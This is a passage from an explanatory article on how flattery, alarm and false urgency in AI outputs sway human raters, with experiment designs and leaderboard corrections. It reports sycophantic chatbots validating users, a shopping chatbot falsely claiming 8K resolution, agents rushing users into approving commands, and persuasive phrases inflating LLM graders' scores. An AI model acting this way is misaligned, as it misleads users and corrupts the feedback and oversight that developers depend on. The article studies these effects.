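The claim has lowered detection by 15 points. If the claim makes users suspicious and they read for longer, detection may improve. The clock experiment gives an estimate of q, but it can't show how long people will read after seeing the claim. A claimed deadline may also worry people enough that they notice less in the same 20 seconds, which would change q.

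As with moods, people may discount a feeling of hurry when it has a visible outside cause, such as a clock. Someone who believes a false deadline may instead think a quick look was sensible.

Time pressure from an experiment's design is easily confused with urgency in a chatbot's messages. In Wei and colleagues' study, participants had 50 seconds to answer each message, and a flashing red light marked the limit. Nothing the chatbot wrote created this pressure. Every participant worked under it, whichever chatbot they faced, so the study can't show what effect it had. The results may also apply mainly to people who feel hurried.

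There is very little direct evidence about how urgency in AI outputs affects the people rating them. None of the experiments described here compared people's scores or approvals for the same output with and without a false deadline. Akbulut and colleagues included false urgency among eight cues but reported no separate result for it in their written findings. Sabour and colleagues' model hardly used it. The earlier study of dangerous commands in Anthropic's coding agent was about repeated approvals, not deadlines.

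Phishing emails are a familiar source of false deadlines, such as a warning that an account will close tonight. The effect of these deadlines on clicks, even if measured precisely, would be a poor estimate of their effect on whether users approve an AI agent's requests. Both actions take a single click and may be hard to undo, but the recipient of a phishing email usually has no reason to expect it, whereas the agent's user assigned the task and wants it finished.

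### What people skip when they are in a hurry

Some evidence concerns hurry that comes from the user's own circumstances. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes interviews with 12 regular users of AI. Under time pressure, these users put finishing the task ahead of understanding how the AI had produced its output. One admitted that they were "more mindless" and accepted lower quality when rushing. Another said they might not even notice the lapse when really busy.

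When asked more generally what they did once they stopped paying close attention, participants said they skimmed summaries, skipped outside checks and approved commands without examining them. One would try a few functions of a finished program and move on without reading the code. These habits would also leave a false claim about a deadline unchecked. However, these are recollections from a small group, and none shows that an agent's words made them hurry.

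The researchers then watched 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code was correct. In others, it contained an error that an automatic check caught, or a *silent defect* that passed the check. The study did not vary time pressure.

People corrected the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks and missed it in 43. In 79 per cent of the misses, they rated their confidence in the code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one, so a developer could not have used these ratings to find the bad approvals. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were a better guide, averaging 3.49 for missed defects and 4.14 for corrected ones.

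Participants spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect and 10.8 minutes on those where they corrected it. Some of the extra time may have gone into making the correction, so the difference is weak evidence that haste causes errors. A more telling sign is that participants who found the defect spent 62 per cent of the task without typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43 per cent for those who missed it.

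Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the tasks in which people caught the defect from those in which they missed it. Such measurements would therefore not have helped a tester identify careless approvals, at least for this kind of work.

A warning from the automatic check may briefly make people more careful. When a task with a visible failure came just before one with a silent defect, people corrected the defect in 12 of 24 cases. When a task with correct code came in between, they corrected it in only 1 of 11. These numbers are small, and having seen a visible failure at some earlier point made no overall difference.

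This need not conflict with the finding that frightened readers missed more fallacies. A failed check draws attention to a fault in the agent's work, so the obvious response is to inspect that work. When a report warns of an intruder, the reader's attention goes to the network and the obvious response is to disconnect something, so the reader may become very careful about the network while taking less care over the report.

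### Hurry without a deadline

An agent can also hurry its user without mentioning time. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that agents produce plans, actions and explanations faster than people can review them, and repeatedly ask for approval while the user is trying to do something else. Their paper is an argument based on earlier research and contains no experiment on urgency. If they are right, removing every false deadline from an agent's messages would still leave much of the pressure in place.

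This makes it harder to design a fair test of false urgency. Researchers would have to keep the number, length and pace of the requests the same and change only the sentence about the deadline. Some users would see no deadline, some a false one and some a real one that they could confirm by opening a maintenance schedule. The requests would also have to include both safe and dangerous commands, because otherwise a user who refused everything under pressure would look like a careful reviewer.

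The researchers would also need to record how long each user read, whether they opened the full command, and whether they checked the schedule. If a false deadline increased approvals of dangerous commands and shortened reading time, hurry would be a plausible explanation. If approvals rose but reading time stayed the same, users might instead have judged that missing the deadline was worse than taking the risk. Asking users to score the request afterwards would show whether urgency also makes an agent's work seem better or only speeds up approval.

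## Experiments that separate the reaction from the content

A false deadline can make users feel rushed, or it can give them an apparent reason to take a risk. Similarly, a compliment can please a student or persuade them that their essay is good. To separate the effect of the feeling from that of the reason, an experimenter has to vary one while holding the other constant.

### Removing the praise and keeping the advice

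The most direct method is to write two versions of an output with the same information and show each to a different, randomly chosen group of raters. One version of the essay review includes compliments, while the other has only the suggestions. Similarly, one version of a report begins "Someone may already be inside your network!" and the other begins "The log may show unauthorised access."

*The Decision to Verify* (2026) examines how people rely on chatbots when they look things up. To keep the facts the same, the researchers had a neutral chatbot write a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, then had a warm chatbot rewrite both. Every warm answer opened with "Amazing question!" and continued with emotional words and emojis. Complimenting the question gives people no reason to think the answer is right, so if warmth makes them trust a wrong answer, they are probably not treating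 the compliment as evidence. But the comparison can't separate the effects of the compliment from those of the emotional words and emojis.

Compliments in a review often contain useful information. "Your argument is mature because it separates the crash from the depression that followed" praises the student and tells them what works. Deleting the sentence would remove that information too, and the review might then deserve a lower score. Some alarm comes from the fact itself. A patient will worry on reading that two drugs together can cause serious bleeding, however flatly a model writes it, so rewriting can remove only the alarm that the wording adds.

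Removing praise also makes an output shorter, and length alone can affect its score. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023), in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*, tested the effect of length at NeurIPS 2022, a large machine learning conference. They padded copies of ten paper reviews with useless text, such as repeated headings and the paper's abstract, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly gave each of 458 reviewers of other papers at the conference either an original or a padded version. The originals scored an average of 3.73 out of 7 and the padded versions 4.29.

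The 487 useless words raised the score by 0.56 points. If the gain were proportional to length, the length of a ten-word compliment would add only about 0.01 points, but the length of a 200-word warning would add about 0.2. Replacing the deleted words with neutral ones avoids this problem.

Language models can rewrite thousands of outputs, but they tend to change more than they should. In the experiment on emotional wording and fallacies, even the techniques that the researchers retained damaged the reasoning in up to 13 per cent of cases. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied which features of a text raise the scores that reward models give. They found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors when they asked it to change something else about the text, and those corrections can raise a score too.

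Their remedy is to rewrite the text twice. Suppose a flattering review contains typing errors and scores 6.0. Praise is worth 0.6 points and clean spelling 0.3 (invented figures). A model that removes the praise also fixes the spelling, so the new version scores 5.7, and the praise appears to have been worth only 0.3. If the model then puts praise back, the score rises to 6.3. Both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so comparing them gives the right answer:

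effect of praise = score with praise removed and restored − score with praise removed = 6.3 − 5.7 = 0.6.

The errors cancel if the model makes the same kinds of accidental change in both directions, and if those changes affect the score by the same amount with or without praise. Reviews could break the first condition, because a model restoring the praise might invent a reason for it, such as that the student weighs sources carefully. The two versions would then differ in content again. Reber and colleagues also tested their method on reward models, not people. A person who read both versions would notice what had changed, so each rater should see only one.

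These experiments distinguish between removing a feature from outputs that have it and adding it to outputs that lack it, because the two effects can differ substantially. Removing flattery shows a developer how much it contributes to existing scores, while adding it to plain outputs shows how much a model could gain by learning to flatter.

If rewriting an output without its compliments lowers the score, the compliments had raised it, but the rewrite doesn't show whether they did so by affecting the rater's mood. If the average score stays the same, the compliments may have had no effect, or they may have pleased some raters and irritated others. Such mixed reactions would probably make the scores more spread out with the compliments than without them.

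### Measuring the rater before and after

An experimenter can test whether a flattering review improves raters' mood by asking how they feel before and after reading it. A second group should read a plain review for comparison, because reading any review might be tedious. Suppose average mood on a seven-point scale rises from 4.5 to 5.3 in the flattering group and falls from 4.5 to 4.2 in the plain group (these figures are also invented). The flattering review then leaves mood 1.1 points higher than the plain one would have. This difference estimates g, the output's effect on mood, but not how much mood changes the verdict.

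Naveed and Fain's study of policy discussions asked people about their opinions and confidence, rather than their mood, before and after the discussions. The initial questions let them see which individuals had lost confidence, not just which group ended up with less. They also randomised the order of the three topics so that a group's average would not depend on whether people were fresh or tired when they discussed plastic bans.

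A second study measured what people did with an AI's feedback. Each of 198 participants wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. After each first draft, the participant asked one of the four versions of the assistant for feedback at least twice, then revised the email. Another model, GPT-5.6-Sol, graded the drafts from 0 to 5 without information about which assistant had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or the last.

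The quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between the versions of the assistant. This doesn't establish that the feedback was equally good, because better feedback may not improve short emails on everyday subjects much. But assessing the emails as well as people's mood is useful for studying flattery, since a mood questionnaire alone can't provide evidence that a rating is too high. If flattering feedback improves people's mood and earns a higher rating but leaves their emails no better, that is some evidence that the rating is too high.

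Physiological measurements don't require raters to stop and think about their feelings, which could change how they judge the output. But a fast heartbeat can accompany delight as well as fear. Heart rate also varies for reasons unrelated to the text, such as having just climbed the stairs.

A change in readers' emotional state shows that an output can affect how they feel. Finding no change is harder to interpret, because any alarm may have faded before readers reached the questionnaire. Asking earlier helps, but interrupting readers halfway through a report could disrupt the mood the experimenter wants to measure.

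### Warning the rater

If people inflate a score because a compliment pleased them, telling them about the compliment might help them correct the score. In June 2026, Lujain Ibrahim, Myra Cheng and colleagues tested such warnings in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*.

They recruited 2,800 people online and analysed the results of 2,610. Each participant had been in a dispute such as excluding someone or interfering in another person's business. They discussed it for eight turns with a version of GPT-4o that the researchers had told to treat the user's actions as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable. The only difference between groups was a banner that stayed above the conversation:

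- One group saw no banner.
- Another saw a statement that the chatbot was AI, not human.
- A third saw a warning that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- The last saw the same warning, plus a statement that this had been shown to harm people's relationships and well-being.

Telling people only that the chatbot was AI had no detectable effect on any measured outcome. The table shows how much the two explicit warnings changed people's answers compared with no banner, in standard deviations. The last two rows include 95 per cent confidence intervals.

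| | Warning about agreement | Warning that also mentioned harm |
|---|---|---|
| Moral trust in the AI | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in its performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Likelihood of returning | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Perceived quality of replies | No significant change | −0.14 |
| Feeling understood, validated and cared for | No significant change | No significant change |
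| Belief in having been right | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

Even the largest of these effects, a difference of 0.18, is small. In random pairs of one person who saw no banner and one who saw the warning, the person who saw no banner would report more moral trust only about 55 per cent of the time.

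The warnings reduced people's trust in the AI, but did not reliably make them less sure that they had been right or more willing to make amends. A modest benefit is still possible. Before the experiment, the researchers chose 0.15 standard deviations as the smallest effect that would matter. For both warnings, the interval for how sure people were that they had been right includes effects larger than that, as does the shorter warning's interval for willingness to make amends. Only the longer warning's effect on willingness to make amends is clearly smaller.

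The researchers offer three possible explanations. Warnings may change what people think of the AI on reflection but not the feelings, such as being understood, through which sycophancy works. People may accept that a chatbot can mislead others but doubt that it is misleading them. Or the warnings may give people a false sense that they understand the system and can safely rely on it.

The results could also have an explanation that doesn't involve feelings. After eight turns, the AI has given people several arguments for their side of the dispute, and someone who trusts the AI less can still find those arguments convincing. The warning also didn't tell people that they were wrong, only that the chatbot might agree with them if they were. The results therefore fit an emotional explanation but don't favour it very strongly.

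Every participant talked with the sycophantic model, so the study can't show how much of the model's total influence remained despite the warnings. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, people's belief that they had been right increased. That increase gives a rough idea of the influence the warnings had to counter, but it comes from different people.

The lower quality rating in the group that read about harm is also ambiguous. People may have discounted the pleasure of being told they were right, as intended. Or they may have marked the product down because it carried a warning, as they might have done with an honest chatbot. Adding a non-sycophantic model, with and without the warning, would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose a flattering review scores 6.6 and a plain one 6.0 without a warning. If the warning lowers them to 6.2 and 5.6, it has made raters stricter without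 correcting for flattery. If it lowers the flattering review to 6.1 and leaves the plain one at 6.0, it has removed most of the flattery's advantage.

Warning people that an AI may flatter them changes how they judge both the AI and their own feelings. Schwarz and Clore's soundproofed-room trick could avoid this. An experimenter might tell half the raters that the interface's colours tend to improve people's mood. This gives them another explanation for feeling pleased, but no reason to doubt the AI or its compliments. If this reduces the flattering review's advantage, pleasure probably caused the part that was lost. The method may suit alarm better, because the original trick affected only people in low moods. It also requires lying to the raters, who may not believe the lie.

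Another way to prepare people is to satisfy the need that flattery appeals to. In one of Chan and Sengupta's experiments on flattery from marketers, people read a department store's leaflet that complimented their dress sense. According to HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where the two worked, people who had first written about one of their good traits were not affected by the compliments, and their gut reactions to the store were less favourable than those of people who hadn't.

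This state-variation test did detect the influence of flattery, apparently because the writing task changed how much people gained from a compliment. In the simple additive model, by contrast, a comedy raises everyone's mood but doesn't change the compliment's effect. Testers who want to vary the rater's state from outside might therefore do better with a task that affects self-esteem than with one that only cheers people up. It is less clear whether such a task would work on a paid annotator who is judging an AI's compliments about somebody else's prompt.

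### Asking someone who wasn't praised

A student and a bystander can both rate a review that flatters the student. If the student gives it a five and the bystander gives it a three, the wording can't explain the difference, because both read the same review.

Psychologists studying *ingratiation* (trying to make oneself liked, often by flattery) have compared ratings from its targets with ratings from people who only observed it. Gordon (1996), in *Impact of Ingratiation on Judgments and Evaluations*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that ingratiation slightly improved ratings of a person's performance and had a much clearer effect on how well others liked them. The results also differed between targets and observers.

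Rogers, Sezer and Klein (2023), in *Too Naïve to Lead*, explain why observers might be harder to win over than the person being flattered. People who are flattered enjoy it, feel they owe something in return and already tend to think well of themselves, so they seldom examine the flatterer's motives. None of this applies to observers, who are quicker to suspect an ulterior motive. In studies with 4,612 people, those who saw a leader do favours for a flatterer often thought the leader had naively fallen for the flattery.

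The evidence closest to the essay review comes from the same NeurIPS conference as the padded reviews. Goldberg and colleagues asked authors to rate the reviews of their own papers, and asked other people to rate the same reviews. They then found 418 pairs in which one review recommended accepting a paper and the other recommended rejecting it. In each pair, the same author had rated both reviews, neither review was more than one and a half times as long as the other, and their average ratings from non-authors were within a point of each other.

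Authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on a seven-point scale. They also considered it better supported, more constructive and better informed about the paper, so asking narrower questions did not remove the difference. Among people who had not written the papers, ratings were not strongly connected to how favourable a review was.

The matching was not exact, but imprecision alone is unlikely to explain the result. Even if non-authors had rated every favourable review a full point higher, 0.41 points would remain. A stronger objection is that authors know more about their papers, so they may have noticed a negative review misreading a proof when a non-author could easily miss it. A recommendation to accept could also help someone's career, which makes it more than praise. Goldberg and colleagues did not assign the recommendations at random, so their study can't separate pleasure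 at a good result from these other influences.

Bystanders may also react to the praise. Cavazza and Guidetti tested this in *Captatio Benevolentiae* with speeches by fictitious candidates. In their second experiment, 134 Italian university students read a short speech addressed to either students or farmers. Half the speeches complimented the audience's creativity and intelligence. The table shows how participants rated the candidate out of 7.

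| | With the compliment | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech to students | 4.52 | 4.27 | +0.25 |
| Speech to farmers | 4.34 | 4.02 | +0.32 |

The compliment improved the candidate's rating by about as much when it was meant for farmers as for students like the participants. Cavazza and Guidetti suggest that people who hear someone praise others conclude that the speaker is kind. The overall effect only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), and the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate difference between the audiences. Still, anyone who had treated the speech complimenting farmers as a neutral baseline would have concluded that flattery added nothing.

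Envy can have the opposite effect. In *Observing flattery*, Chan and Sengupta argue that people who see someone else receive an apparently sincere compliment may approve of it on reflection but also compare themselves with the person praised. HKUST (2016) describes a final experiment in which people who had watched a salesperson flatter someone else became more willing to buy an expensive, stylish pair of jeans, which made them feel more fashionable. Similarly, a student who reads a review praising another student's prose may judge the review slightly more harshly out of envy.

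Some studies of AI already use bystanders. For the first part of *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 291 people each read one of sixteen excerpts from other people's conversations with chatbots about stressful subjects. Depending on the excerpt, the chatbot was neutral, tried to understand the user's viewpoint, expressed concern or shared the user's feelings. This is a sensible way to learn what people recognise as sycophancy, but it may overstate how readily they would recognise it in a reply to themselves. Judging as bystanders may also help explain why people rated very flattering replies lower in *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework*, where they read replies to written conflicts rather than to conflicts they had brought to the AI.

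A fairer comparison would use pairs of students who had written essays on the same subject and read each other's. Each student would rate a review of their own essay and a review of their partner's, and the experimenter would choose at random which reviews contained flattery. Suppose, for illustration, that flattery raised ratings by 0.9 points when the review was of the student's own essay and by 0.3 when it was of their partner's. The extra 0.6 would be the effect of being the person praised. Students would still know their own essays better, but that should affect their ratings of flattering and plain reviews equally.

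The 0.6 would still include more than the effect of mood, because people more readily believe compliments about themselves. It would also leave out any pleasure the flattery gave bystanders. The experiment also needs many raters, because raters often disagree. When two people at NeurIPS rated the same two reviews, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30 per cent of the time, not counting ties.

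For urgency, the bystander could be someone who reads the agent's request but has no use for the database. They would feel less rushed, but would also lose nothing if the maintenance window closed. If they rejected a command that the user approved, they might have read it more carefully or had less reason to take a risk. Recording how long each person spent reading would help distinguish these two explanations.

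### Waiting for the feeling to pass

Raters may score more accurately after they have calmed down. If an output's lead in the ratings shrinks overnight, that would suggest a passing feeling had contributed to it, although delay does not always weaken the effect of flattery.

In another of Chan and Sengupta's experiments with the department store, people chose between a coupon from the store that had flattered them and one from a store that had not. According to HKUST, 54 per cent of those who chose immediately took the flattering store's coupon, compared with 80 per cent of those who chose three days later. The compliments were obviously insincere, and people could discount them while they remembered why. After three days, the discounting seems to have worn off while the favourable impression remained, so waiting would have made these people worse judges of the store.

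This result involves choosing a coupon, whereas a rater judges the quality of a text and can reread it. But a student who rereads the review three days later to score it will also reread the compliments, and may be just as pleased as before. A student who scores it from memory may remember that it was encouraging but forget what it suggested. People who have already given a score may also repeat it to be consistent, so an experimenter should assign some raters to judge immediately and others only after the delay.

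Raters who wait longer can also learn whether the advice worked. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used this idea in *RLHS* to improve training feedback. They call it *hindsight* because people give their ratings after learning what happened. An ordinary rating given straight after a conversation often requires *foresight*, a prediction of how useful the advice will be.

Their argument can be written in simplified form. Let s be a fact that the user can't yet see, such as whether a television has the resolution they need, and let U(s) be how good the purchase is for them if that fact holds. After the conversation, the user is in an internal state z, which includes whatever the chatbot has led them to believe. The value they foresee is

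the average of U(s), with s drawn from b(s | z),

where b(s | z) is the user's belief about the television. The chatbot can raise this value without finding a better television, by making the user too optimistic. In hindsight, the user knows s, so there is no belief left for the chatbot to inflate. When real outcomes would take too long or cost too much, Liang and colleagues have an AI model simulate them without seeing the conversation.

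The researchers tested this with 200 people in ten shopping scenarios. Participants had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and asked a chatbot about products whose features they could not see. The researchers had trained one version of the chatbot on feedback given immediately after simulated conversations, and another on feedback given after simulated outcomes. Participants decided whether to buy and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the service again.

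| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of regret | 0.64 | 0.23 |

The actual value was −1 for buying a product that failed the requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, with cheaper products scoring higher.

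People were about equally satisfied with the two chatbots before they learned the outcome, although one led to much worse decisions. In one example from Liang and colleagues, a model trained on immediate feedback falsely claimed that two products had 8K resolution, while a model trained on hindsight feedback truthfully said that none did. A developer who collected only immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the more honest chatbot.

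The fall from 3.74 to 2.65 does not measure how much a good mood had inflated the earlier ratings, because buyers learned something important between the two ratings and did not wait long before the second. Disappointment with the product may also have affected the second rating. Isolating the effect of time would require another group that waited just as long but learned nothing.

Hindsight also corrects only part of the problem. The formula assumes that the chatbot can influence the user's belief about the television but not how satisfied the user is with a television of known quality. In practice, a user might forgive a charming chatbot for a mediocre purchase. And many outputs, such as condolence letters, have no later outcome as clear as the grade on an edited essay.

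### Watching the next item

If flattery improves a rater's mood, the mood may last until the next output in the queue. To test this, an experimenter can give half the raters a flattering essay review and the other half a plain one, then show everyone the same summary of a bus timetable. Because the compliments are unrelated to the summary's quality, higher scores from the flattered group would suggest that flattery had changed the raters themselves.

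By the time they judge the timetable, the mood has become an outside influence, like the mood from a comedy. In the earlier additive model, the timetable's score is

Q + b·r·g,

where Q is now the timetable's own quality and r is the share of the flattering review's lift in mood that remains. With g at 2 and b at 0.8, as before, and a quarter of the lift remaining, the timetable gains 0.4 points. Unlike the comedy experiment, this measures mood that came from flattery, including the tendency of some raters to be both easily pleased and easily swayed.

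For alarm, the next item should contain a known error so the experimenter can count how many raters find it. For urgency, the next item could be a request with no deadline, and the experimenter would record whether users still hurried. Attention does seem to carry over sometimes. In the study of coding agents described earlier, people corrected more hidden defects when the previous task had failed a visible check, although the numbers were small.

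In a test of this kind, the experimenter has to change what comes first and keep the next item identical. Naveed and Fain's randomised topics don't provide such a test, because each participant used the same version of the assistant, flattering or not, in all three discussions.

Asking raters to judge a bus timetable after they have read compliments from an AI can give misleading results. If both outputs come from the same AI, raters may like that AI better after the compliments, so the timetable should carry another system's name. Contrast can also hide or reverse the effect of a good mood, since a timetable may seem cold after two paragraphs about the rater's rare talent. Something similar may happen outside experiments. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* cites evidence that conversations with sycophantic AI reduce people's satisfaction with their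 real social interactions.

Finding no carry-over is only weak evidence that flattery didn't affect the rating of the flattering review itself, because a compliment could add a full point to that rating without changing the next item's. The pleasure may have faded within seconds, or raters may have known exactly where it came from and kept it out of their judgment of the timetable. As Schwarz and Clore point out, emotions with a known source spread less readily to other judgments.

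### Using a language model as the judge

When a language model judges outputs, the developer can clear its context between items, so a compliment in one item won't affect its judgment of the next. The model also doesn't get tired after fifty requests, and it can judge thousands of rewritten versions this way.

A language model used as a grader can give a flattering output too high a score. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) added persuasive phrases, including flattery, to otherwise identical answers to mathematics problems. The phrases raised language models' scores for incorrect answers by up to 8 per cent on average. They also affected comparisons between two answers. Larger models were not much more resistant, and instructions meant to counter the persuasion did not remove its effect. The study tested models available in 2025, so the size of the effect may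 have changed.

The result is easy to interpret in mathematics because a compliment can't make a wrong answer right. The models may have learned from human writing that praise and high scores tend to go together, so the result doesn't show that they had anything like a mood. Either way, the developer gets scores that depend on something unrelated to correctness.

Keeping persuasive text away from the judge is safer than relying on the judge to ignore it. In Naveed and Fain's writing study, the grading model saw only the emails, not the assistant's comments on them. The model could still misjudge which email was better, but the assistant could not sway it by praising the participant. This works when an output leads to something the judge can assess separately, such as a revised email or a program that either runs or doesn't, but judging the comments themselves requires someone to read them.

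| Design | What it holds fixed | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite the output | Facts and advice | Whether praise, alarm or a deadline changes the score | May remove information; leaves the cause unclear |
| Measure before and after | The person | How much reading changes the rater's state | Doesn't show the effect on the verdict |
| Warn the rater | The output | Whether raters can discount its influence | May also lower scores for honest outputs |
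| Ask a bystander | The output | The effect of being the person addressed | Bystanders react too, and have less knowledge and less at stake |
| Delay the verdict | The output | Whether its advantage lasts | Rereading, forgetting and new information |
| Check the next item | The next item | Whether a change in the rater outlasts the output | Contrast can hide it; no carry-over proves little |
| Use a language-model judge | The judge's starting point | A score without human mood or fatigue | Persuasive wording can still raise the score |

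## Votes and feedback from deployed systems

The experiments described so far involved at most about ten thousand people, who knew they were in a study. Public ranking sites and chat products collect judgments from millions of people asking their own questions. But nobody assigns the tone of the AI's replies at random, so the records are better evidence of which replies people like than of why they like them.

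### How an arena collects votes

The ranking site Arena, previously called Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley. In the procedure that *Chatbot Arena* (2024) describes, a visitor asks a question, gets answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and only then sees the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, the site still works this way, and votes from people who already know the names don't count towards the rankings. By June 2026, Arena had collected more than 82 million votes.

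Hiding the models' names keeps loyalty to a company out of the vote, and showing both answers to the same person mostly cancels out the effect of their prior mood. But the voter is usually the person who asked the question, so a compliment at the start of one answer flatters the voter.

Arena picks the competing models largely at random, so comparing two models is something like running an experiment. This doesn't hold for comparing two tones, because an answer's tone depends on which model wrote it and what the visitor asked.

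Developers can also use the votes to choose a tone. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, the site's policy as of April 2026, lets them enter several unreleased variants of a model under code names and see the results privately. If five variants are equally accurate and a developer releases the one with the best score, it could end up releasing the most flattering one without training any model on the votes.

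### Adding tone to the ranking

Arena ranks models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives each model a single number for its strength. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added a term for style. When model A meets model B, the chance that A wins becomes

σ( β_A − β_B + γ·z ),

where β_A and β_B are the models' strengths, z is the difference in style between the two answers, and γ is how strongly votes go with that difference. A computer estimates all of these together from the votes. The site can then rank models by β, which estimates how they would compare if their answers had the same style.

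For length, z starts from the difference between the two answers' lengths in tokens (word fragments), divided by their combined length. A 20-token difference therefore gives about 0.02 (20/1,020) for answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but about 0.33 (20/60) for answers of 20 and 40 tokens. Li and colleagues also counted headings, lists and bold text, but length mattered most.

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues extended the method to tone and emoji count in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, calling the result *sentiment control*. They used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort the chatbot's side of each conversation into one of five tones, from "very negative" (angry, sarcastic or strongly dismissive) to "very positive" (extremely enthusiastic and encouraging).

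| Tone | Won against neutral replies | Coefficient, with length and formatting in the model | Coefficient, without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | +0.029 | +0.042 |
| Positive | 59% | +0.015 | +0.026 |
| Neutral | – | −0.026 | −0.046 |
| Negative | 36% | −0.043 | −0.052 |
| Very negative | 54% | −0.003 | +0.001 |
| Emoji count | – | −0.004 | −0.005 |

Very positive replies also beat negative ones 78 per cent of the time. Neutral replies lost to every tone except negative. They lost even to very negative replies, perhaps because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them and prefer the one that complies. When the researchers adjusted for style and sentiment together, the expressive models Grok-3 and Llama-4-Maverick-Experimental fell in the rankings, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

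A positive coefficient means that a feature was associated with more votes after the regression adjusted for which models were competing. The win rates are not adjusted in this way, so part of the 64 per cent may reflect stronger models being more cheerful. Tone appears to matter more when the regression leaves out length and formatting, probably because enthusiastic replies tend to be longer and the tone coefficient then includes some of the effect of length. Length had a coefficient of 0.238, about eight times that of a very positive tone.

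The emoji coefficient is slightly negative in both versions, so emojis did not go with more votes once the regression accounted for tone. This is some evidence against the idea that voters reward any cheerful decoration, but the coefficient is too small to conclude that voters dislike emojis.

### A pleased voter or a better answer

Suppose a visitor asks two models to repair a program. One repairs it and reports the fix enthusiastically, while the other replies flatly that it can't find the fault. The first gets the vote and deserves it for the repair, but in the data the vote looks like a win for a very positive tone.

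Controlling for each model's strength doesn't separate the effect of tone from that of answer quality, because the same model may sound cheerful when it has succeeded and flat when it hasn't. Negative replies may lose partly because some of them are refusals, which a classifier could easily label "slightly dismissive". *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* acknowledges that positive tone and good answers may go together. Even if tone and quality were unrelated, the votes don't record how the voters felt.

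Adjusting for tone can therefore remove real quality. In an invented example, voters don't care about tone at all, but models are cheerful when they have solved the problem. The regression wrongly estimates that a cheerful tone is worth 0.3 on the Bradley–Terry scale. Model A solves more problems than model B, so 80 per cent of its replies are cheerful, compared with 20 per cent of B's. The adjustment reduces A's lead by about

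0.3 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.18.

If A was ahead by 0.18, the two models now tie, although A is better.

Sentiment control can also miss flattery. A review that calmly calls a student's weak argument unusually mature might count as neutral, and the five tones don't distinguish deserved from undeserved praise. They don't cover alarm or urgency either. A sober warning that someone may be inside a home network would probably count as neutral, because it isn't enthusiastic, dismissive or sarcastic.

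The method is safer when it corrects for features that can't make an answer better, such as whether the answer appears on the left or right. In May 2026, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena found that voters in one type of battle favoured the model on the left, and it added a term to the regression to correct for this.

The *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Waiting may make voters impatient, so this is one of the few corrections that might account for the voter's state of mind. Whether to adjust for loading time depends on the purpose of the ranking, since a slow answer is also less useful to someone in a hurry.

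Li and colleagues hoped to run randomised trials of length and formatting. An arena could run similar trials of tone, using plain and warm rewrites like those described earlier, to learn whether warmth wins votes from people with real questions.

### Checking facts instead of tone

In its post on sentiment control, Arena promised to add it "soon" to every category of the leaderboard. The site's changelog, which runs from July 2025 to late October 2026, has no entry for it. The changelog does show that in August 2025 Arena stopped adjusting its search rankings for style by default, because style seemed to have different effects there than in ordinary chat.

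In July 2026, Arena added a more direct check on whether voters reward bad answers. It extracts factual claims from a sample of replies and has AI search agents estimate how likely each claim is to be true. In ordinary text battles, it checked more than 1.3 million claims and judged 87 per cent true. The models voters preferred were only slightly more accurate than others, and most of the top models lost points as accuracy received more weight.

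Visitors have to turn this correction on. When they do, accuracy counts for 25 per cent of the ranking and votes for the rest, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026). Arena worries that a stylish answer may hide errors, but it doesn't regard rewarding style as a mistake in itself, because clear communication is part of a good answer.

Fact-checking removes the need to decide why someone voted as they did. A false report of an intruder can lose points whether or not it frightened the voter. But fact-checking is much less useful for flattery. Arena excludes opinions, such as whether a president is doing a good job, and "your argument is unusually mature" is also an opinion. A review that leaves out a broken table may contain no false statements.

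Other recent additions don't fill this gap. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, an Alignment Index introduced in October 2026 covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive claims to have completed a task, but not flattery. Arena also now offers rankings of new models that replace human voters with a reward model trained on past votes. If those votes favoured flattering replies, the reward model may favour them too.

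### What people say they value and what they reward

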